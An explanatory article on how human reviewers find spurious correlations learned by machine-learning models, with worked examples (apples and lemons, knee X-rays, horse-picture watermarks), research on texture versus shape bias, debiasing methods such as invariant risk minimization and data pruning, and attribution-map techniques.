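# How human experts review learned patterns to find spurious correlations in training data

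## What is a spurious pattern, and how does a model come to learn one?

A spurious pattern is a regularity that lets a machine-learning model get the right answers on its training data but is not an acceptable basis for the task. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a model can learn to answer "cow" whenever a picture contains a green field, and it then fails on a cow on a beach. A model with such a fault can still score very well in testing, so people called reviewers also inspect what a model has learned and decide which of the patterns it uses are acceptable. Reviewers work on image classifiers, medical models and language models, usually with a good deal of help from software. People disagree about how much of the judgement itself software could take over.

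### What training rewards

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, such as apple or lemon. To train one, developers collect examples, attach the correct category (the label) to each, and run a procedure that changes the model's internal numbers in small steps so that its outputs match the labels more closely. ResNet-50, an image network long used as a standard test subject in research, has 25.6 million of these numbers. Training produces a decision rule that nobody wrote by hand. A learned pattern is a regularity in the inputs that this rule uses.

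The training procedure measures the gap between outputs and labels, not why an output was right. If grass predicts "cow" in the photographs, a step that makes the output depend on grass narrows the gap, and so does one that makes it depend on horns and udders. *Shortcuts*, a 2020 article in The Gradient by Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, Robert Geirhos and Claudio Michaelis, explains that a network will often use the background when it is easier to pick out than the animal.

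Before using a model, developers set aside a random part of the collection, the held-out test set, and measure the model's accuracy on it after training. A model that has only memorised its training photographs does badly on this test, but one that identifies cows by the grass does well, because the held-out photographs come from the same source and also show cows on grass.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, describes a small demonstration. They trained a simple network on images of stars and moons. Every star was in the upper right or lower left corner, every moon was in one of the other two corners, and the moons were smaller than the stars. At least three rules fit these images: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels. All three also work on held-out images of the same kind, so accuracy on those images can't show which rule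 the network learned. The network had learned position, and when they broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

In shortcut learning, a model learns a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails once conditions change. An older name for this is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed, in the early 1900s, to do sums by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reacting to tiny, unintended movements of the person asking the question. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, a paper on skin cancer diagnosis, still uses the name: a "Clever Hans" predictor is a model whose results seem correct but rest on spurious correlations in the training data.

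### Apples and lemons

Suppose a training set holds 500 red apples and 500 yellow lemons. A colour rule (red means apple, yellow means lemon) classifies all 1,000 correctly, but a shape rule (round means apple, pointed at the ends means lemon) does too. Holding back 200 of the fruit for a test would not distinguish the two rules, since both classify those correctly as well.

The model then goes to work in a shop, which presents it with 60 red apples, 40 yellow apples and 100 lemons.

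| Fruit in the shop | Number | Colour rule: correct | Shape rule: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apples | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Yellow apples | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lemons | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All fruit | 200 | 160 (80%) | 200 (100%) |

The colour rule scores 80% overall, but it gets every yellow apple wrong and everything else right. This pattern is hard to see from the overall score, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup of examples where the model does worst. Here it is 0% for the colour rule and 100% for the shape rule.

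The gap between overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy widens as the group that the faulty rule gets wrong becomes rarer. If the shop had 96 red apples and only 4 yellow ones, the colour rule would score 196 out of 200, or 98%, and its worst-group accuracy would still be 0%.

However, worst-group accuracy accounts for yellow apples only if someone thinks to treat them as a group and has some to test on, and the training set contained none.

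Reliance is the degree to which a model's output changes when a pattern is added to or removed from the input. If someone edits an image of a red apple to make it yellow, the colour rule changes its answer because it relies completely on colour, while the shape rule, which does not use colour, gives the same answer. Reliance can be measured without deciding whether it is a fault.

### Acceptable for which task?

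A core pattern is a learned pattern that is an acceptable basis for the task, so the same pattern can be core for one task and spurious for another. When the task is to tell apples from lemons, shape is core and colour is spurious. Colour becomes the core pattern if the task is to sort bananas by ripeness, and shape is useless because green, yellow and brown bananas have much the same shape.

The cues that networks rely on also differ between fields. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, trained ResNet-50 networks on everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial and satellite images, then suppressed one kind of cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. Networks for everyday photographs lost the most accuracy when local shape was suppressed. Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets,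 though the chest X-rays had no colour to remove. Texture mattered more for aerial and satellite images than in the other two fields, which is plausible when the categories include farmland and housing. A reviewer who expected every network to rely on shape would therefore reject many sound networks for medical, aerial and satellite images. But heavy reliance on colour doesn't show that a network is sound, because the tint of a stained tissue slide can also reflect which laboratory stained it.

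Written words inside a picture are another case. Users want a model that processes scanned documents to read them, but reading them is a weakness when a misleading caption can change the name the model gives to an object. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, laid the name of one object over a photograph of another. Human observers named the photographed object 67.5% of the time. Models in one current family, Qwen3.5, did so between 29.4% and 96.5% of the time, and neither extreme is wrong in itself.

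Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledged that the choice of intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though people often have firm expectations. Their definition of a shortcut relies on whether the rule fails when conditions change. Judging whether a rule is acceptable can also exclude rules that keep working. For example, a lender might find that skin colour still predicts repayment in every new town but have to refuse to use it.

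### Texture and shape in image networks

The best-known real counterpart of the fruit example concerns texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They used software to combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, two standard networks of the period.

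The researchers traced this preference to the data. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to hold the outline of a cat, still had the right category among its five best guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures. Texture was enough to do most of the task, so training rewarded relying on it. The researchers then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly selected paintings, which made texture useless as a predictor. On the repainted pictures, the small-patch network's score fell to 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose shape in 81% of the cases where shape and texture conflicted, even though its architecture was the same as before.

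Whether texture is spurious here depends on the images the network has to classify. Fur is a real property of cats, and its texture may work perfectly well for sorting ordinary photographs. It is a bad basis for classifying drawings, silhouettes or poor-quality images, which people can cope with but on which the 2018 networks did much worse.

Burgert and colleagues later criticized this measurement because the texture in the 2018 pictures filled the background as well as the object, and because people answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. In their own experiment, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after a smoothing filter removed much of the texture, but only 28% after they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76%. These results suggest that the older networks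 depended more on small pieces of shape, such as an ear or a wheel rim, than on texture. With a newer training recipe, the same architecture kept 62% on the shuffled pictures, and CLIP, a network that learns by matching images to captions, kept 76%, the same as people.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that human observers often could not agree on what the texture in the 2018 pictures was supposed to be. With cleaner pictures, ResNet-50's measured preference for texture was 0.49, about even, compared with 0.77 with the old ones. However, the new method presents each cue in its pure form, so it measures which cues a network can use rather than which cue it follows when two disagree.

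Standard networks still classify images mainly by texture rather than shape. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, put the usual share of shape decisions at 0.2 to 0.4, and their own conventionally trained ResNet-50 scored 0.34. They raised it to 0.90 by imitating infant eyesight, using blurred, faint and dull pictures early in training and sharp ones later. That version lost some accuracy, but a milder one reached 0.70 without losing any. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also reports that standard vision encoders rely mainly on texture, and that adding language to the training shifts them towards shape.

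Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, score higher. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found that such models made 53% to 74% of their decisions by shape when choosing from a list. The score also depends on details unrelated to what a model has learned. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the test pictures for a large CLIP-type model that had scored 0.60. Its score rose as they increased the blur, without any retraining.

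Silhouettes offer a more direct check because they contain no texture, but two recent studies using them had mixed results. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 80 silhouettes of common objects to 45 models, including closed commercial ones, and 34 of the models named them more accurately than the human observers had. However, the human answers came from the 2018 experiments, in which people saw each image for only a split second. Only four of the 34 models also matched people in which silhouettes they got wrong. In *BareBones*, Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026) used silhouettes of 1,160 Pokémon, which are cartoon creatures. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 79% on full-colour pictures to 49% on silhouettes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 78% to 23%.

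*BareBones* goes too far in treating the fall as universal. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 27% in both conditions, and on a set of thin objects the open models lost about one percentage point on average. Many Pokémon differ only by a horn or a tail, and *BareBones* shrank every silhouette to at most 200 pixels, which it acknowledges may explain some of the errors. The most likely reading of the two studies together is that the best models of 2026 can name a common object from its outline, but their scores fall much more when there are many similar categories. Either way, a reviewer cannot assume that a new model does or doesn't share ResNet-50's faults.

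### Beer, beans and knees

In the fruit example, the model could have learned a sound rule. A group at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital network, tried a task that had no sound rule. They trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient abstained from beer or from refried beans. There were more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, and they came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research collection funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* calls the models' success surprising, while a 2026 article, *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, calls it moderate.

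A knee X-ray doesn't show whether a patient eats beans. The researchers found that the models were using differences in X-ray equipment and marks of the clinic that took the scan. This may also explain how the models predicted beer drinking. If patients at one clinic drink less than patients at another, anything that identifies the clinic also predicts drinking.

Removing those cues helped only a little. Co-author Brandon Hill said that when the team blocked one, the model would "instead learn another it previously ignored". A model could even learn to predict the year the X-ray was taken. A reviewer who finds and removes one spurious pattern may therefore just lead the model to rely on another.

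The fault was obvious because the task was absurd. Had the label been early arthritis, the same equipment cues could have produced a similar score, and most readers would have believed it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues describe a real case, a pneumonia model that did well on scans from the hospitals that had supplied its data and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the film, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting such faults, lists models that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Doctors insert the drain to treat the condition, so a model that relies on drains is least useful for patients who have not yet been treated.

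### What a review consists of

The first of the three steps in human review of a model is to make its learned patterns visible. A reviewer might use an attribution map, a picture that marks the parts of an input that most affected the output, or recolour a few apples and check whether the model's answer changes.

Next, the reviewer judges whether each pattern is core or spurious for the task. This requires knowledge from outside the training set. If colour and shape always agree across a thousand fruits, for example, the data can't show which of the two is core. In the knee example, the outside knowledge was that this kind of diet leaves no mark on an X-ray.

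The last step is to act on the verdict. For the fruit model, developers could add yellow apples to the training set or alter the model so that colour no longer affects its output. The model that predicts beer drinking from knees cannot be repaired into a sound one, so the sensible action is to drop the prediction.

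## Why can the training data alone not show which pattern is spurious?

In the fruit example, judging that colour is spurious requires knowing that the task is to name the fruit. No analysis of the thousand pictures and their labels can recover that fact, because they don't contain it.

### Two tasks with the same training set

One developer wants a program that names fruit, and another wants one that names colours. Both use the same photographs of 500 red apples and 500 yellow lemons. The fruit developer labels apples 1 and lemons 0, and the colour developer labels red things 1 and yellow things 0, so their training sets are identical.

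Suppose someone builds a detector, a program that takes a training set and outputs the spurious pattern in it. Both developers give it the same input, so both get the same answer. The spurious pattern is colour in the fruit task and shape in the colour task, so either answer is wrong for one of them. Choosing at random doesn't solve this, because a detector that outputs "colour" 70% of the time is right about the fruit task 70% of the time and about the colour task at most 30% of the time. Taking more photographs of the same kind wouldn't help either, because the two training sets would still be identical.

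This argument covers only what the training data can show by itself. The data can show which patterns predict the label, and tests on a trained model can show which of those patterns it relies on. Software could also identify the spurious pattern if it had more information. If the labels were "apple" and "lemon" instead of 1 and 0, an AI system that had already learned those words could guess the task, but it would be using knowledge from outside these thousand pictures.

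### When the patterns disagree

Patterns in real training sets rarely match the labels perfectly, but Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that the exceptions do not, in general, reveal which pattern is spurious. They call a feature invariant if it directly causes the label, because its relation to the label then stays the same when other conditions change. Their data come from several environments, such as different places or years, mixed together with no record of which environment each example came from.

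Their worked example has handwritten digits in red or green. Shape, colour and label each have two possible values. Out of 10,000 pictures, the features match the label this often:

| What matches the label | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 6,375 |
| Colour only | 2,125 |
| Shape only | 1,125 |
| Neither | 375 |

Two different processes could have produced exactly these numbers. In the first, shape decides the label, except that 25% of labels flip at random, and colour is then set to match the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, colour decides the label, except that 15% of labels flip at random, and shape is then set to match the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Under both processes, shape matches the label in 75% of all pictures and colour matches it in 85%, but the spurious feature is colour in the first and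 shape in the second.

Keeping the environments separate would show which pattern is spurious. If shape decided the label, shape would match it 75% of the time in both environments, while colour would match it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. If colour decided the label, colour would match it 85% of the time in both, and the rate for shape would differ. Mixing the pictures removes this difference. The general theorem shows that for any mixed data set of this kind, another history yields the same data but has different invariant features.

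Lin and colleagues then built both versions as real image sets and trained models on them. In the test images, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time, so a model that relied on it would do much worse than guessing.

| Training method | Uses known environments | Accuracy when shape is the right basis | Accuracy when colour is the right basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
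| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL infers the environments from the behaviour of a first, faulty model. It appears to remove spurious patterns on the usual version of this test, where shape is the right basis for prediction. The version where colour is the right basis shows that EIIL has a built-in bias toward shape, which happened to be correct in the usual test. Only the method that used the real environments did well on both versions.

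Lin and colleagues showed that side information, such as the time or place of a photograph, can replace a full record of environments under two conditions. The side information must add nothing about the label once the invariant features are known, and it must be varied enough that every spurious feature becomes unstable under some split of the data. They tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with smiling as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Ordinary training reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst test condition. Adding one other annotation, such as whether the person looked young, made no difference, but adding seven, none of them for gender, raised accuracy to 67.3%.

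People therefore didn't have to name gender, but they did have to choose suitable annotations. In a task that involved classifying land from satellite data, location worked better as side information than climate, because climate itself helps predict what grows in a place. Knowing that requires some understanding of how the data arose.

### Is every single-word pattern spurious?

Another way to avoid the question of purpose would be to reject all simple patterns. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues proposed this in *Competency Problems* (2021) for tasks that test whether a program understands language. People work out the meaning of a sentence from words in combination, so no single word should give any information about the label. With two labels, p(y | x) should be 0.5 for every word x, so half the reviews that contain "amazing" should be positive and half negative. Any departure from 0.5 counts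 as spurious, since "amazing" can follow "not" or be sarcastic.

Gardner and colleagues modelled why real data sets are so often unbalanced. For example, writers might start with balanced examples but discard a fraction r of the negative ones that contain "amazing". Positive examples then make up 1/(2 − r) of those that contain the word, which is 50% when r is 0 and 67% when r is 0.5. Collecting more examples from the same writers doesn't reduce the bias, but makes it easier to detect statistically.

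They turned this into a test and applied it to SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs with three labels (the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither). Because they tested 28,000 words, they set a very strict threshold. An even split among the labels would be 33%. By their formula, a word that occurs 100 times counts as an artifact if it appears with one label about 57% of the time, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%. A very large number of words met this threshold, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near". These words also influenced a trained model, which gave the matching label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability than it did for words that scored low on the test.

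The two-task argument applies even to this test. The test uses only the data, but someone first has to decide that single words should be uninformative for the task. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is to sort film reviews, but misleading if the goal is to build a machine that understands how people express feelings. They also concede that some strong correlations are not artifacts. When "of" follows "have" and a noun, for example, it nearly always belongs with the noun, and a program can legitimately use that pattern.

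Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that the criterion treats very different patterns alike. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. It is easy to imagine a reviewer who dislikes pizza, but hard to imagine one who uses "amazing" as an insult. If "the pizza was amazing" becomes "the movie was amazing", the review is still positive, but if it becomes "the pizza was greasy", the review turns negative. Eisenstein would therefore focus on words like "pizza", which correlate with the label even though replacing them doesn't change it.

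The test can also miss words that matter. Suppose a data set has four short reviews, with "was great" and "wasn't disappointing" labeled positive, and "was disappointing" and "wasn't great" labeled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no word is informative on its own and the data set passes the test. Yet changing any one word reverses a review's meaning. Eisenstein also showed that such perfect balance is extremely rare, because each additional grammar rule adds a condition the data must meet.

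Using the swapping test instead of correlation still requires judgement, because someone has to know what the label should be after the swap. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, describes such tests as changing a property that "an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant" to the label. Eisenstein concluded that "no meaningful definition of spuriousness or robustness" is possible without domain knowledge. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) notes that many words researchers call spurious do affect the correct label, so neither criterion fits them. The word "not" is probably one of them, since it can reverse a sentence's meaning and still be a poor basis for choosing the label on its own.

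### Four meanings of "spurious"

Knowing the task may still not be enough, because people object to patterns for different reasons. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, analysed 65 research papers and found four standards in use: a pattern should be relevant to the task, generalise to new data, be one that a person would use, and not cause harm. In statistics, by contrast, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal.

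These standards can conflict. The brightness of the night and the height of the tide both depend on the phase of the moon. Brightness doesn't cause tides, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious, but it is stable and could be used to predict tides fairly well. A program that detects abusive comments might learn that comments mentioning a minority are more often abusive. Bell and Wang describe this as a true and stable fact about online abuse, so the pattern generalises. But it fails the standard of harm, because a program that relies on it will also flag innocent comments by and about the same people.

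Human likeness can also conflict with generalisation. If a medical model found a reliable sign of cancer that no doctor uses, the sign would generalise without being human-like, and most patients would want the model to use it. Similarly, the colour rule for fruit works on everything in a shop that will only ever sell red apples, although a person naming fruit would hardly rely on colour alone.

Each standard also leaves something for a person to specify. To judge whether a pattern generalises, someone must say where it should hold, since it may hold in the next city and fail on the next continent. Relevance depends on the available labels. Bell and Wang describe an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding a tench, a kind of fish. The only correct label is "tench", so researchers would treat the angler as irrelevant background, though the angler is arguably the subject of the picture.

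I

### Methods that never name the pattern

The strongest reason to doubt this is that some methods reduce a model's reliance on a spurious pattern without anyone identifying it. Jung-Eun Kim of North Carolina State University said in the university's *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI* that the aim was to "sever spurious correlations even when we know nothing about those spurious features". If that works in general, a reviewer's knowledge of the task is helpful but not necessary.

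Training on several environments is the best understood of these methods. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagined cow photographs from two countries, with cows on grass in 80% of one set and 90% of the other. The link between grass and cows is strong in both but varies, while the animal's own features are the same everywhere. The method looks for a representation of the pictures on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment. In its practical form, training minimizes this sum over environments e:

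error(e) + λ × (slope of error(e) when the model's output is scaled up or down)²

The slope is zero when no rescaling would fit that environment better. A model that relies on grass can't have a zero slope in both countries, because it should be more confident where grass is more reliable. The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes a nonzero slope.

For this to work, the environments must differ in the spurious pattern and agree on the core one. Suppose the fruit data now include 10 yellow apples among the 500, and two suppliers delivered 250 apples each. If one sent 9 of the yellow apples and the other sent 1, the share of red apples differs (96.4% against 99.6%), and the method can use that difference. If each sent 5, there is no difference to use. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that splitting a data set at random gives no useful environments, and that splitting it by an arbitrary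 variable can create new spurious correlations. The developer therefore has to know which divisions are meaningful. Even with good environments, the practical form of the method can fail. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures on coloured digits, most clearly when colour was the right basis for prediction.

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) took another approach. They trained a model briefly, then trained a second model, giving much more weight to the training examples the first one got wrong. If the first model relies on a spurious pattern, its errors should mostly be examples where that pattern fails. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%. On CelebA, with blond hair as the label and gender as the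 spurious pattern, it rose from 47.2% to 81.1%.

These are large gains, but they depended on people who knew the pattern. Liu and colleagues chose settings such as the length of the first training run by checking worst-group accuracy on a smaller set of examples, with the background or gender marked by people. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than ordinary training had achieved with the marked examples. They acknowledge that the method "requires the practitioner to be aware of any spurious correlations". However, just 119 marked pictures were enough to reach 86.9% on Waterbirds.

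The first model's errors also mix different kinds of examples. On Waterbirds, they included 87.5% of the worst group, water birds over land, but only 19.1% of the errors belonged to that group. Chen (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, warns that the errors may include examples no model could learn, and found mislabelled examples among them. Removing outliers before giving the errors more weight produced equal or better accuracy.

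Other methods make different assumptions about how a spurious pattern appears in a model's internal representation. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, 2025) breaks up clusters in that representation, assuming that spurious attributes probably caused them. It reports worst-group accuracy comparable to that of methods with marked examples. If the core pattern had formed the clusters, breaking them up would work against the developer.

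### Removing the hardest examples

The North Carolina State method, described in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025), removes examples instead of giving them more weight. It started from an experiment on small photographs in ten categories. The researchers drew a line through 100 pictures of one category, 0.2% of the training set, and later through test pictures of another category. The network misclassified nearly all of these test pictures when the 100 training pictures had been hard to classify without the line, but almost none when they had been easy. This is plausibly because the network could already classify the easy pictures by their contents and needed the line only for the hard ones.

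Early in training, developers measure how far the model's prediction for each example is from the label. They then drop the hardest examples, those with the largest errors, in the same proportion from every category and train a new model on the rest. Mulchandani and Kim tested this method on a gender classifier trained on pictures in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Dropping a small share of the hardest pictures greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, without anyone having to mark who wore them.

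Starting again with a new model appears to matter for removing a spurious pattern. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that continuing to train an existing model without the examples that caused the pattern left it about as strong as before.

This is evidence for the objection, but only for weak spurious patterns, where examples with the pattern are spread evenly from easy to hard. A strong pattern makes the examples that contain it easy, so the hardest examples are mostly those without it. Mulchandani and Kim say that dropping the hardest examples is then "not feasible". For the standard tests with strong patterns, including Waterbirds, they used labels showing which training pictures had the spurious pattern. NC State's announcement mentions the record results on such tests but not the labels. A developer who doesn't know what the pattern is often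 won't know how strong it is either.

Difficulty can have other causes too. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), which introduced the difficulty score, describes high-scoring examples as "often noisy or difficult". Noisy examples and difficult ones need different treatment. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) found that existing methods for dropping training data can produce highly biased classifiers.

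### Ten pictures

In the fruit data, much depends on what the difficult examples are. When 10 of the 500 apples are yellow, the colour rule still classifies 990 of the 1,000 fruits correctly, or 99%. Its 10 errors are yellow fruits labelled "apple".

Suppose a developer makes each of the colour rule's 10 errors count 50 times. The training set is then equivalent to one with 1,490 examples, and the colour rule gets 990 of them (66%) right. The shape rule gets them all right, so training now strongly favours shape. But if the 10 pictures are actually lemons mislabelled "apple", the shape rule gets them wrong too and also scores 66%. The model can do better only by memorising those lemons or by finding an accidental feature that sets them apart, such as a shadow, and it may then start to call other lemons apples.

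Dropping the hardest 2% of each category has the opposite effects, assuming the 10 pictures are the hardest in theirs.

| What the 10 pictures show | Giving them more weight | Dropping them |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow apples | Training favours shape | Colour predicts the label perfectly again |
| Mislabelled lemons | Training rewards calling some lemons apples | The labelling errors are gone |

The colour rule makes the same number of errors in both cases, so its score can't distinguish them. A program that compared shapes could, but only if someone had specified that shape is what matters. A person who knows the task can look at the ten pictures and tell within a minute which case it is. They need to know the task because for the colour developer, whose label 1 means red, ten yellow apples with that label are mislabelled.

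## How does a reviewer get to see what a model has learned?

A reviewer can see that ten pictures show yellow fruit, but nobody can see a colour rule in the millions of numbers inside a trained network. Reviewers therefore use software to make the rule visible. For image models, the three main kinds of display are attribution maps; concept vectors, which measure how the output responds to an idea such as "striped"; and counterfactuals, which are pictures altered just enough to change the model's answer.

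### Attribution maps

An image network computes a score for each category and picks the highest. The simplest attribution map shows how much one of these scores would change if each pixel changed slightly. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, write the value for the pixel at position (a, b) as a gradient:

∂h_k(x) / ∂x_(a,b)

Here x is the picture and h_k(x) is its score for category k. The software computes this value for every pixel and colours the pixels where it is largest.

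The gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. Suppose a model's score for "apple" is 3 × redness + 1 × roundness. The gradient is 3 for redness and 1 for roundness in every picture. But in a picture of a pale apple with redness 0.1 and roundness 0.9, roundness adds 0.9 to the score and redness adds 0.3, even though the gradient is larger for redness.

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the score itself. It starts at the output and works back towards the pixels, and at each layer it shares out a unit's relevance R among the units that feed it:

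R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) × R_j

The term z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit has relevance 6 and received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes back 4 to the first and 2 to the second. At the end, the relevance values of all the pixels add up to the model's score.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods on a network that had learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Skilled players dig a tunnel at the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The relevance maps marked the ball and, later in training, the tunnels. The gradient maps marked the area around the ball, where moving it would have changed the score most. They never marked the tunnels, so a reviewer with only the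 gradient maps would have missed the network's main strategy.

### The watermark on the horse pictures

The same researchers examined two models trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarizes many small patches of a picture and applies a linear rule to the summary. On horses they performed about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier. (Average precision is high when a model ranks the horse pictures above the others.)

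The network's attribution maps marked the horse and rider, while the older classifier's maps marked the lower left corner, where some of the pictures had a small copyright watermark. About a fifth of all horse pictures had the watermark, and those pictures came from the same horse-themed website. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the watermarks.

A marked corner only suggests that a model relies on it, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures. When they removed the watermark from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier labeled it "horse". The older classifier also recognized a considerably larger share of horse pictures with the watermark than without it. That comparison alone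 would be weak evidence, since pictures from one website may be alike in other ways, but the edits changed only the watermark.

Looking at maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture in a category.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, in this case a grid of 20 by 20 squares.
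3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it.
4. Use the links to estimate how many separate groups there are, and assign each map to one.
5. Show the groups to a person.

The fourth step uses a matrix L = D − W. W has a 1 for each linked pair of maps and a 0 everywhere else, and D has each map's number of links on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of L are numbers that summarize its structure, and the number of them that equal zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Suppose three maps mark the horse, three mark the corner, and each map is linked only to the other two in its group. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. If one stray link joins the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Real maps usually have such stray links, so the software looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump.

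For the older classifier, the analysis found four groups of horse pictures. In one, the maps marked a horse and rider. In another, they marked hurdles and other parts of a riding scene. In the other two, they marked the watermark. One of these groups held upright pictures and the other wide ones, presumably because the watermark falls in a different square of the grid in each. Grouping the photographs themselves did not separate out the ones with the watermark, which covers only a few pixels.

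The researchers had already found the watermark by looking at single maps, so this tested the method on a known fault. The method also found a new fault. The deep network accepts only square pictures, so the developers had filled the gaps at the edges by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures the filler was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had inspected maps from all 20 categories by hand without noticing this. When they changed the type of filler, the network's output changed strongly.

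The software only sorts the maps. It separated the hurdles and the watermark in the same way, so a person has to decide whether a hurdle is an acceptable reason to answer "horse". The reviewer also has some choice in how to group the maps. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, which recreates the horse analysis in an interactive viewer, recommends looking at several groupings first because different problems can call for different ones.

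### What a map leaves out

An attribution map shows where a pattern is but not what it is. If a map marks the whole apple, the model could be using its colour, shape or texture. *AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this by grouping pictures by what is in the marked regions. To form the groups, it weights the network's internal description of each picture by that picture's attribution map. The software then shows each group as a tile with its typical visual features, and a person labels the group as core or spurious.

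Maps are also poorly suited to patterns that have no particular location. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a slight shift in colour or brightness between medical scanners. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin-image classifiers with the help of dermatologists. The researchers think maps would probably have missed most of the patterns they found, such as darker pigmentation or the number of colours in a mole.

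A further problem is that a model may use several spurious patterns in different parts of different pictures, so an average over all the maps can hide them. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, published a method for this in August 2026. It compares the attribution maps of three models:

- the model under review
- a model trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as the background in bird pictures
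- a reference model trained for the original task on data where that attribute is roughly balanced.

For each picture, the software divides the three maps into the same grid and ranks the squares in each by average attribution. It then adjusts the rankings for the model under review and the attribute model by removing whatever the reference model's ranking can predict, and correlates what is left. A high correlation suggests that the model under review uses the same regions as the attribute model, beyond what the task explains. Because the correlation is a sum over the squares, the software can map how much each square contributed. It computes a corresponding map for the regions that the task does explain, then groups the pictures by both maps.

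Achara and colleagues tried this on five data sets, including chest X-rays, skin images and tissue slides. Within a data set, they found several groups that differed in location and error rate, which can help a reviewer decide which pictures to open first. Masking the task regions made the models much less accurate, so those maps mark areas the models rely on.

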